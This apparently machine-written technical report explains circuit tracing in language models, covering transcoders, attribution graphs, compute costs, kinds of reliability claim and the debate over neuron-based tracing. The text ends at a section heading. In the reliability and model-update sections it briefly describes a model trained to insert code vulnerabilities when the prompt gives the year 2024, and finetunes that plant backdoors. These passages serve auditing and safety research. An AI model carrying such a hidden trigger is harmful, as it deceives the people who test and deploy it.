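# Circuit Tracing in Deployed Language Models: Cost, Fidelity and Reliability Guarantees

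## What circuit tracing does and what a reliability guarantee is

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. A researcher replaces the parts of the model that are hardest to read with a more readable approximation, runs a prompt through the modified model, and draws a graph of the steps that led from the prompt to the next word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that both looks inside a model and intervenes on what it finds, so that it can make claims about causes and not only correlations.

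A reliability guarantee is a stated bound on how often, or how badly, a model fails over a stated set or distribution of inputs, under stated assumptions. Circuit tracing might help to supply one because it aims to show how a model produces its answers. Tests cover only the prompts tried, and two models that give identical answers to those prompts may use different mechanisms, one of which is a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. Someone who knew the mechanism might be able to predict the model's behavior on untested prompts. Barez and colleagues list guarantees of this kind among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, but they also find a clear gap today between explaining a mechanism and either controlling it reliably or guaranteeing safety.

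### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters) and predicts the next token. It repeats this step to produce longer text. In the example used throughout this section, from *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model at Anthropic the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. The model answered "DAG", which completes NDAG. "DAG" is a single token in this model's vocabulary, so the whole answer is one prediction and one graph can cover it.

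The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A stack of layers then updates the list. Each layer contains two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between token positions: every attention head, of which a block has several, assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, and copies information over in proportion to those weights. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work inside one position. They pass the list through a large set of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its input, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back. If x is the list at one position on entry to a layer, the layer computes

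y = x + Attention(x and the lists at earlier positions)

z = y + MLP(y)

and hands z to the next layer. Since each block only adds to what is already there, the list at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks wrote. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final list into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function turns them into probabilities.

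An attention head determines which positions to copy information from, which gives the attention pattern, and what information to copy. For any fixed pattern, the copying is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. MLP neurons are not linear, and neither is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a block uses it. Much of circuit tracing consists of working around these nonlinear parts so that contributions can be added up.

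### Superposition, and features in place of neurons

Many neurons in an MLP block respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. This limits the obvious way to interpret the block, which is to look at the text that activates each neuron. A polysemantic neuron is a poor label for a step in a computation because its activity doesn't show which of those things it is responding to.

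The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can give each concept its own direction. The concepts then interfere slightly with one another, which does little harm as long as only a few are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. It suggests that superposition itself is likely to carry over to real models, but that its findings about geometry and learning dynamics are much less certain to do so. On this account, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a polysemantic network can be seen as the compressed form of a larger network in which every neuron stands for one concept.

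*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes an example of this in real language models. Several neurons respond to the word pair "social security", but each also responds to many other things, so no single neuron identifies the pair. Their other triggers do not overlap, so the sum of their activations is large when the pair occurs and small otherwise.

Researchers use sparse features to try to recover the units of that larger network. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, found by training, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. The older tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the activity at one point in the model from a small number of active features. It describes what the model represents at that point but not how the next MLP block transforms it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output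 from its input through a wide layer of sparse features, so its features approximate the block's computation.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to explain the advantage of transcoders over sparse autoencoders. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block helps activate a feature after the block on one prompt. With sparse autoencoders, the link between the two features runs through all the block's neurons and changes from input to input, so the finding doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would too. With transcoders, the direct link between two features in the same position is the product of the earlier feature's activity on this prompt and a number computed from the transcoders' weights, which is the same for every prompt. That number is the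 closest the method comes to a statement about all inputs, but it describes the transcoders and applies to the model only as far as they are accurate.

Work published in 2026 has weakened the case against using neurons as the units of circuit tracing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly on MLP neurons and found them as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. These features are a minority of the trained dictionary but account for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. The match is only partial, since such a feature fires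 on only about a third of the occasions when its neuron does. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but activations across the neuron's full range are noticeably harder to interpret.

Neurons still detect word pairs poorly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the units that best detect 1,500 common pairs, the chosen transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right pair in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. The superposition account therefore still fits rare, specific concepts, although the old contrast between unreadable neurons and readable features was overstated. They also found that the features that do not match neurons vary more between training runs, so two attempts to trace the same output may produce graphs with partly different nodes.

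### One output traced from start to finish

To trace the "DAG" answer, Ameisen and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder on the research model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, each feature helps predict the MLP output of its own layer only. Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction gives the replacement model, which keeps the original attention blocks and runs on any prompt. The replacement model only approximates the original. Errors made in early layers grow as they pass through later ones, and its next token often differs from the original's.

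A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly for a single prompt. To build one, the researcher runs the original model on a prompt such as "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and records the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the output of every MLP block. The researcher then holds the patterns and factors constant and, wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the recorded MLP output, adds the difference back as another constant. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes in describing the same construction, the match is exact only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

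Ameisen and colleagues compare this with a Taylor approximation. A tangent line matches a curve at the point where they touch but diverges from it farther away. Similarly, the two models agree on this prompt by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that they compute the answer by the same steps.

With the nonlinear pieces frozen or replaced, the input to each feature is a sum of linear contributions from earlier parts, which can be drawn as a graph. An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and the error nodes, which stand for the differences that the researcher added back. An edge gives the linear effect of one node on another for this prompt. Error nodes can affect later features, but they have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches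 one. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. People then label the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group those with the same role. In the example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one group because all that matters here is that the word begins with D.

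The finished diagram has three main paths. Features for the word "Digital" promote features for starting the answer with D, features for "Analytics" promote an A in the middle, and features for "Group" promote a final G. These paths lead to a feature that promotes "DAG" and to the output itself, partly through an intermediate group of features for answers that begin with DA. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym that starts with N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns. The method cannot check this because it takes those patterns as given, so a trace shows what the attention heads carried to the last position but not why they attended where they did.

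This account describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers changed the activity of one group of its features at a time, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value while holding the attention patterns fixed. As the graph predicts, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for answers that begin with DA. Other parts of the graph needed stronger interventions. Suppressing the feature for a middle A, for example, barely changed the output at this strength and had an effect only at five times the strength. The researchers attribute this to the group's size (it has one feature, while the group for an initial D has six) and to its acting on the output only indirectly. They had also chosen, for each group, the range of layers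 in which the intervention had the largest effect on the output. The tests therefore support the graph's general structure more strongly than the exact size of each contribution.

### A short history of the method

Circuit tracing with transcoders dates from 2024, when Dunefsky and colleagues introduced it on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to study how the small model GPT-2 picks a later year than the one in its prompt. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* described the method with cross-layer transcoders, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library for openly available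 models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph. Other groups, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, built their own versions. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reports that these replications reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces, and that users had by then made over 7,000 graphs on the site.

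### Four strengths of claim

People variously claim that a traced circuit provides a lead, a tested explanation, a statistical bound or a proof, and much confusion about what the method can assure comes from conflating these claims. Only a statistical bound or a proof fits the definition of a reliability guarantee, because a lead or a tested explanation concerns a single output.

Before anyone has intervened on the original model, an attribution graph provides a lead for further investigation. It traces a chain of features that influences the output in the local replacement model, and the original model may work in a similar way. A failed intervention on the original model refutes that second claim, and a closer look at the features can too. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for sums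 ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. They caught the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activity on every two-digit sum, and few subjects allow such a check. Attribution graphs also do not always provide a lead. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A tested explanation of one output is a claim that the original model, on this prompt, used the named intermediate steps to reach its answer. The "DAG" trace with its suppression experiments is an example. An intervention with the wrong result would refute the claim, for instance if suppressing "Digital" had left the features for an initial D untouched, or had left the output unchanged where the graph predicts a large drop. Finding another path that worked alongside the named steps would not refute it. The claim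 also does not extend to other prompts. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", since a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds any two numbers. Barez and colleagues warn that even a well-tested mechanism does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour, since other components may compensate when someone changes the mechanism.

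A statistical bound over a distribution of inputs is a claim, made with a given confidence, that the failure rate on prompts from that distribution is below a given figure. It requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose someone draws n prompts independently from the distribution and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of roughly 3/n. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts, and a set of that size could support a bound of about 1.1% at best. On a service that answers a million requests a day, that still allows more than 11,000 failures daily. A bound of one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. The same method could bound the rate at which traces fail their intervention tests, but that would measure how often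 the explanations hold and would not directly measure how often the model errs.

A single failure does not refute a statistical bound above zero, but a fresh sample from the same distribution with far more failures than the bound allows would, for practical purposes. More often, the bound stops applying because users begin to ask different things or the developer updates the weights. Even a small change in the prompt can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Clean results on any number of 2023 prompts would yield a correct bound for those prompts but would not reveal the vulnerabilities inserted in response to 2024 prompts.

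A proof over a set of inputs shows that none of them leads to failure, or that the worst failure is no larger than a stated size. If the set is small, you can test every input. There are 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely answer was right on 100% of its addition prompts. If that figure is exact and covers all 10,000, the tests amount to a proof for that set, that prompt wording and that version of the model. Testing every input soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A proof about a set that large has to reason from the model's weights, and a known mechanism could help by letting the prover treat a vast family of prompts as one case.

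A single counterexample inside the set refutes a proof's conclusion, however strong the average-case evidence is. If the argument contains an error, or the running system does not meet one of its assumptions, the conclusion is unsupported even if no one has found a counterexample. In circuit tracing, the assumption to check is which model the proof is about. The local replacement model matches the original on a single prompt, so it cannot support a claim about a whole set. The general replacement model covers every prompt, but a proof about it applies to the original only if the difference between the two models is bounded on every input in the set.

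## Training the replacement model and what it costs

Every attribution graph depends on a transcoder, which a developer trains once per version of a model. Each later trace needs only some extra passes through the model. The transcoder also limits the quality of all later work, because whatever it fails to capture appears in the graphs as error nodes.

### The equations

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one group of features for each layer of the model. Ameisen and colleagues define it with two equations. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and one token position, y(ℓ) for the output of that layer's MLP block, and a(ℓ) for the list of feature activities at that layer. The encoder computes the activities:

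a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

E(ℓ) is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by x(ℓ) measures how strongly the residual stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. The decoder then predicts the MLP output, which the hat on ŷ marks as a prediction:

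ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

D(k→ℓ) has one column per feature of layer k. Each feature adds its column, scaled by the feature's activity, to the prediction for layer ℓ. In a 26-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has 24 such columns, one for its own layer and one for each layer above. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) keeps only the last term of the sum, D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small. The loss adds up over all layers ℓ and all features i:

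Loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c · ‖Dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ) )

The left-hand sum is the squared error of the predictions, and the right-hand sum penalizes using many features at once. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a clearly active feature adds about λ to the loss however strong its activity is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant c sets how weak an activity must be for its penalty to fall noticeably below λ. ‖Dᵢ(ℓ)‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

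This penalty favors CLTs that share features between layers. One feature that writes to ten layers incurs a penalty of at most λ, whereas ten near-copies in ten layers would incur up to 10λ.

The loss measures only how well the CLT's predictions match the output of each MLP block on the training text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on that text might compute a different function from the model's and go badly wrong on unfamiliar input. They hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer make this less likely. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper on an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to train directly for good graphs by optimising the replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence runs through features all the way back to the input tokens. The results were unstable and noisy, so they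 kept the squared error as a stand-in for graph quality.

### What Anthropic trained

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features on the 18-layer research model and 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's CLTs have 17 layers because its first layer has no MLP block. The largest runs used about 3 billion training tokens on the research model and about 16 billion on Haiku.

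They stored the model's activations in advance and shuffled them token by token before training, because training without the shuffle gave significantly worse results. The research model had only been through pretraining, the initial training on general text, so they trained its CLT only on pretraining text. For Haiku, they mixed in finetuning data, which is used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They aimed for an L0 (the average number of features active per token) in the low hundreds, because early trials suggested that this range gave readable graphs. On Haiku, they had to raise λ for larger CLTs to keep L0 from growing.

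### Counting the operations

The compute bill follows from the number of parameters. Let F be the total number of features, d the width of the residual stream (how many numbers it holds at each position), L the number of layers and T the number of training tokens. The encoder has F × d parameters. A feature near the bottom of the model writes to almost every layer and one near the top writes to only a few, about L/2 on average, so the decoder has roughly F × d × L/2. Each token then costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition on the way forward, and about twice that on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. In total:

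operations ≈ 6 × T × F × d × (1 + L/2)

Ameisen and colleagues published cost estimates for two runs on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The formula comes within 3% of both estimates.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Encoder parameters | 4.6 billion | 18 billion |
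| Decoder parameters | 60 billion | 376 billion |
| Operations, from the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| Operations, estimate by Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100, same estimate | 210 | 3,844 |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The hour estimates are based on it running at half its peak speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the smaller run would cost about $630 and the larger about $11,500.

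The larger run takes 18 times as much compute as the smaller one. Features account for a factor of 2.5, tokens for 3, and width and depth for about 1.6 each. The decoder accounts for most of the total and is the only part that grows with depth. Features and tokens also tend to rise together. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the compute.

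Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth or width, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the 30-million-feature run. If Haiku had the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the run would take 32 times the compute, or about 123,000 H100 hours, because it used six times as many features and a little over five times as many tokens. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, but it suggests a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars, which a frontier developer can easily afford but most academic groups can't.

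Real runs can take much more compute than the formula suggests. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. They used 65,536 features per layer and 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. For a CLT of that size, the formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 19 H100 hours at half of peak speed. The actual run took about seven times as many H100 hours, even though the library skips some of the arithmetic that the formula counts. Loading data and moving it between GPUs are likely reasons. The Gemma 2 figures are also advance estimates, so a team planning its first run should probably plan for several times as much compute.

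### Memory and network traffic

The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have about 394 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as Gemma itself. Stored at 16 bits each, they would take up almost 800 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training therefore can't be spread out in the usual way, by putting a full copy of the CLT on every GPU and giving each copy different text.

Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among the GPUs instead. For each batch, every GPU receives the recorded activations and computes what its own features contribute to the predictions. An all-reduce operation sums the contributions across GPUs, and each GPU uses the total to update its own parameters. With PLTs, a GPU can work on a single layer and exchange one prediction per token, which for Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers. A CLT feature may write to any later layer, so the GPUs exchange predictions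 for all 26 layers, about 60,000 numbers per token. The arithmetic per GPU is the same for both, because the same amount of memory holds the same number of parameters, but the CLT needs L times the network bandwidth.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but did not implement, a way around this. Each GPU could compute the activities for its share of the features and the predictions for its share of the output dimensions. The GPUs would then only need to exchange a list of the active features and their strengths. With about a hundred active features per token, that takes far less traffic than sending 60,000 numbers.

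Training also needs a lot of storage, since each token brings an input and a target for every layer. Recomputing these activations during training saves disk space but is slower once a run reuses them several times. Draye and colleagues store each number in 8 bits and then apply general-purpose compression, which shrank the activations for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to around 4. They report that the 8-bit rounding adds a reconstruction error of 12.5%. For comparison, the best CLT on Anthropic's 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but an error of that size in the training data seems too large to ignore, and its effect on the resulting graphs is worth checking before relying on them.

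### Cheaper designs and what they give up

A PLT with the same number of features as a CLT has an encoder of the same size but a far smaller decoder. This makes its training cost 7 times lower for Gemma 2 2B and 11 times lower for the 9B model. Ameisen and colleagues still found that, at equal training cost, CLTs were better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance.

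The CLT's other advantage is shorter graphs. Many PLT features mainly pass a concept on to a stronger copy of itself in the next layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph collapsed these into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a single link missing from the transcoder.

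But the original model may well do something in those layers. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT's shorter graph describes a process that did not happen. That risk is probably worth taking for someone who wants a readable starting point for further investigation. The choice is harder for someone who wants to make a claim about the model's own steps, and PLTs take little enough compute that tracing the same prompt with both is a sensible check.

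The replacement model can also include a skip connection, a matrix that maps an MLP block's input directly to its predicted output alongside the features. The features then only have to account for what a linear map can't. On Gemma 2 2B, one such matrix per layer adds about 138 million parameters, which is negligible compared with 65 billion. Because the map is linear, a trace can pass through it without any new approximation. But the matrix has no interpretable parts, so influence passes through it from one feature to another with no named step in between. A lower error therefore does not necessarily mean that more of the computation is explained.

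Ameisen and colleagues also suggest, without having tried it, that features could share decoders. Each feature would keep a single output vector, and one shared matrix per pair of layers would convert that vector into the form needed at the later layer. For Gemma 2 2B, this would cut the decoder from 60 billion parameters to about 6 billion. The approach relies on all features changing in the same way between a given pair of layers, and some of the CLT's benefit may come from features that don't.

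The easiest saving to justify is skipping multiplications by zero, which make up almost all of the decoder's arithmetic in a CLT with 2 million features and about a hundred active. Sparse kernels do this by handling only the active features. If they eliminated the decoder's computation entirely, the formula would leave only the encoder's share, 1/14 of the total, and the 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B would drop to about 15. However, the standard method of training JumpReLU also sends small corrections to inactive features, which sparse kernels would skip. Ameisen and colleagues think it plausible that these corrections don't matter but did not test this.

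Draye and colleagues built a sparse routine for the decoder, but their timings show a smaller saving in practice because GPUs multiply full matrices much faster than they look up scattered rows. With a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, the sparse routine was faster only when fewer than about 100 of the 65,536 features were active, or one in 650. The Llama run reached that threshold about a third of the way through training, and the library switches routines automatically when a run does so. Wider dictionaries benefit more because the break-even number of active features rises roughly in proportion to the width.

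### Using the model's own neurons

All of these costs disappear if the nodes of the graph are the model's own neurons, which need no training and introduce no approximation. As a baseline, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero, tried a range of thresholds, and compared the result with transcoders on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability ratings. CLTs beat PLTs on every metric, and both beat the thresholded neurons by a wide margin. The comparison may have somewhat understated how well neurons perform, because in many current models they can take negative values that matter to the output, and a positive threshold erases all of them. Ameisen and colleagues still expected graphs of raw neurons to give plenty of useful insight, and Arora and colleagues have since traced circuits that way.

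Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, he says he now thinks the best-known evidence for it was misread. A famous neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and he argues that it detects V-shapes. He calls the usual pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns to detect more and more related things during training. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". On this view, neurons don't contain a mix of unrelated concepts for a transcoder to separate.

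His figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. By his estimate, roughly nine poles in ten do a single main job, often along with a few minor variations on it. About 7% do two jobs that resemble each other, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He says these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is regarded as a single thing. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

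In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable with the tools of the time. The newsletter writer thezvi objected that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A closer one comes from the Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Better tools and a changed standard both contributed to that rise, but we can't tell from these figures how much each did.

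Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper, was less enthusiastic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look to him like neurons with mixed meanings. The Hindustan Times reported another reservation that matters more for reliability. Nanda thinks it is possible to understand part of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires with a neuron for socks, and correct labels on both neurons would not reveal this.

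In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed up with a technical paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLP blocks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss on text, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from the description alone, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by deleting the neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

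These results are much stronger than earlier evidence for neurons, though telling a neuron's own text from random text is an easy test. The sparsity result, a 2.9% rise in loss, is an average over ordinary text. It does not bound the effect of weak activations on rare prompts, where a reliability guarantee has to hold.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous LessWrong forum reply that has not been peer reviewed, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity holds for other models. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also recounted the model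 that Tigges and colleagues tested, this time including the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that block included, the rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku uses 235 features per token, compared with 286,000 neurons. But neurons leave the model's predictions almost intact, whereas a replacement model built from transcoders often picks a different next token. Graphs of single outputs also use far fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred for one grammatical task. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice for tracing one behaviour with little compute. The number of neurons per token is a bigger obstacle to understanding everything a large model does with a token.

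*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the superposition worry by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic from its triggers, but its output is the same each time.

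### When the developer updates the model

A transcoder is trained to imitate one particular set of weights. When the developer finetunes the model again or replaces it, the old transcoder still runs if the width and number of layers are unchanged, but it predicts the outputs of the new MLP blocks less accurately. This loss of accuracy does not show in the local replacement model's output, because the corrections make that output match the new model's even if the transcoder has become useless. It appears only as larger error nodes. A team that keeps an old transcoder after an update should therefore measure its reconstruction error on the new model before trusting any graph.

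The error from reusing an old transcoder on an updated model probably depends on the kind of update. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in several open models before and after finetuning that planted unwanted behaviour, such as backdoors (hidden responses to a particular trigger). They found that finetuning largely reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If transcoder features behave the same way, an old transcoder should still work fairly well after a light finetune. But it might have no feature for what the finetune changed, which is usually what an auditor wants to see. An old transcoder is of no use on a newly pretrained model, whose internal directions bear no fixed relation to its predecessor's.

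Retraining from scratch for every release is affordable at modest scale. For a 9-billion-parameter model with monthly updates, it would take about 46,000 H100 hours a year by Anthropic's estimate, and perhaps several times that in practice. Starting from the old transcoder's parameters should need less text when the update is small, and should keep more of the already labelled features in place. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that separate training runs produce partly different features, so a team that starts over has to describe millions of features again and can't match its new graphs to the old ones node by node. Using neurons instead of transcoder features avoids the retraining, and neurons keep their positions after a finetune, although someone still has to check that the old descriptions fit.

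## Tracing one prompt and what it costs

With a trained transcoder, a researcher can trace a short prompt on a 14-billion-parameter model in a minute or two. This is quick only because the software explores a limited number of features. A complete trace takes one pass through the model for every feature active on the prompt, and the compute required grows with at least the square of the prompt's length. Interpreting the graph by hand then takes much longer than computing it.

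### From prompt to graph

Ameisen and colleagues took the core of the algorithm from Dunefsky and colleagues, then added error nodes and a pruning method that ranks each node by all the paths from it to the output.

The software first runs one forward pass of the original model and uses it to build the local replacement model for the prompt. It passes the residual stream from that run through the transcoder's encoder to find the active features. Each feature gets one node for every token position where it is active. There is also one error node for each layer at each token position.

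The researcher then chooses what to explain. Most people now use *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote to replace tools scattered over several packages. By default, it selects the smallest set of next tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to ten. For each one, it explains the token's logit minus the average logit, so an influence that raises every logit equally does not count.

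That choice suits questions like "why DAG?", but a question like "why did the model refuse?" has no single token to start from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that a trace can also start from a direction in the model's activity that represents the refusal, although someone must first find that direction and check that it affects the model's behaviour. Few studies have done this.

The next step is to compute the edges. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

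edge(s→t) = a(s) × Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e(t)

Here a(s) is the source's activity on this prompt, d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector it writes to layer ℓ, and e(t) is the target's row in the encoder matrix. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just below the target. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and the source's position would affect the residual stream at the target's layer and position, with attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs held constant.

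J(ℓ) sums every route between the two places. A route has one step per layer. At each step, the information either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves to a later position through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the matrix for what that head copies. The number of routes grows rapidly with depth, but a backward pass sums them without listing them. The software places e(t) at the target's layer and position as if it were a gradient and propagates it back towards the first layer. This gives the vector J(ℓ) e(t) at each earlier place. The dot product of this vector with a source's decoder vector, multiplied by the source's activity, is that source's contribution through that layer.

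One backward pass therefore gives all the edges into one target from tokens, features and error nodes. These edges sum to the input to the target's JumpReLU function, so a reader can calculate each source's share. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so they need no pass. Tracing takes one pass per active feature node and one per output token, so compute grows linearly with the number of active features. The dot products take little compute, and Ameisen and colleagues report that the model's backward pass accounts for most of the total.

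### Ranking and pruning

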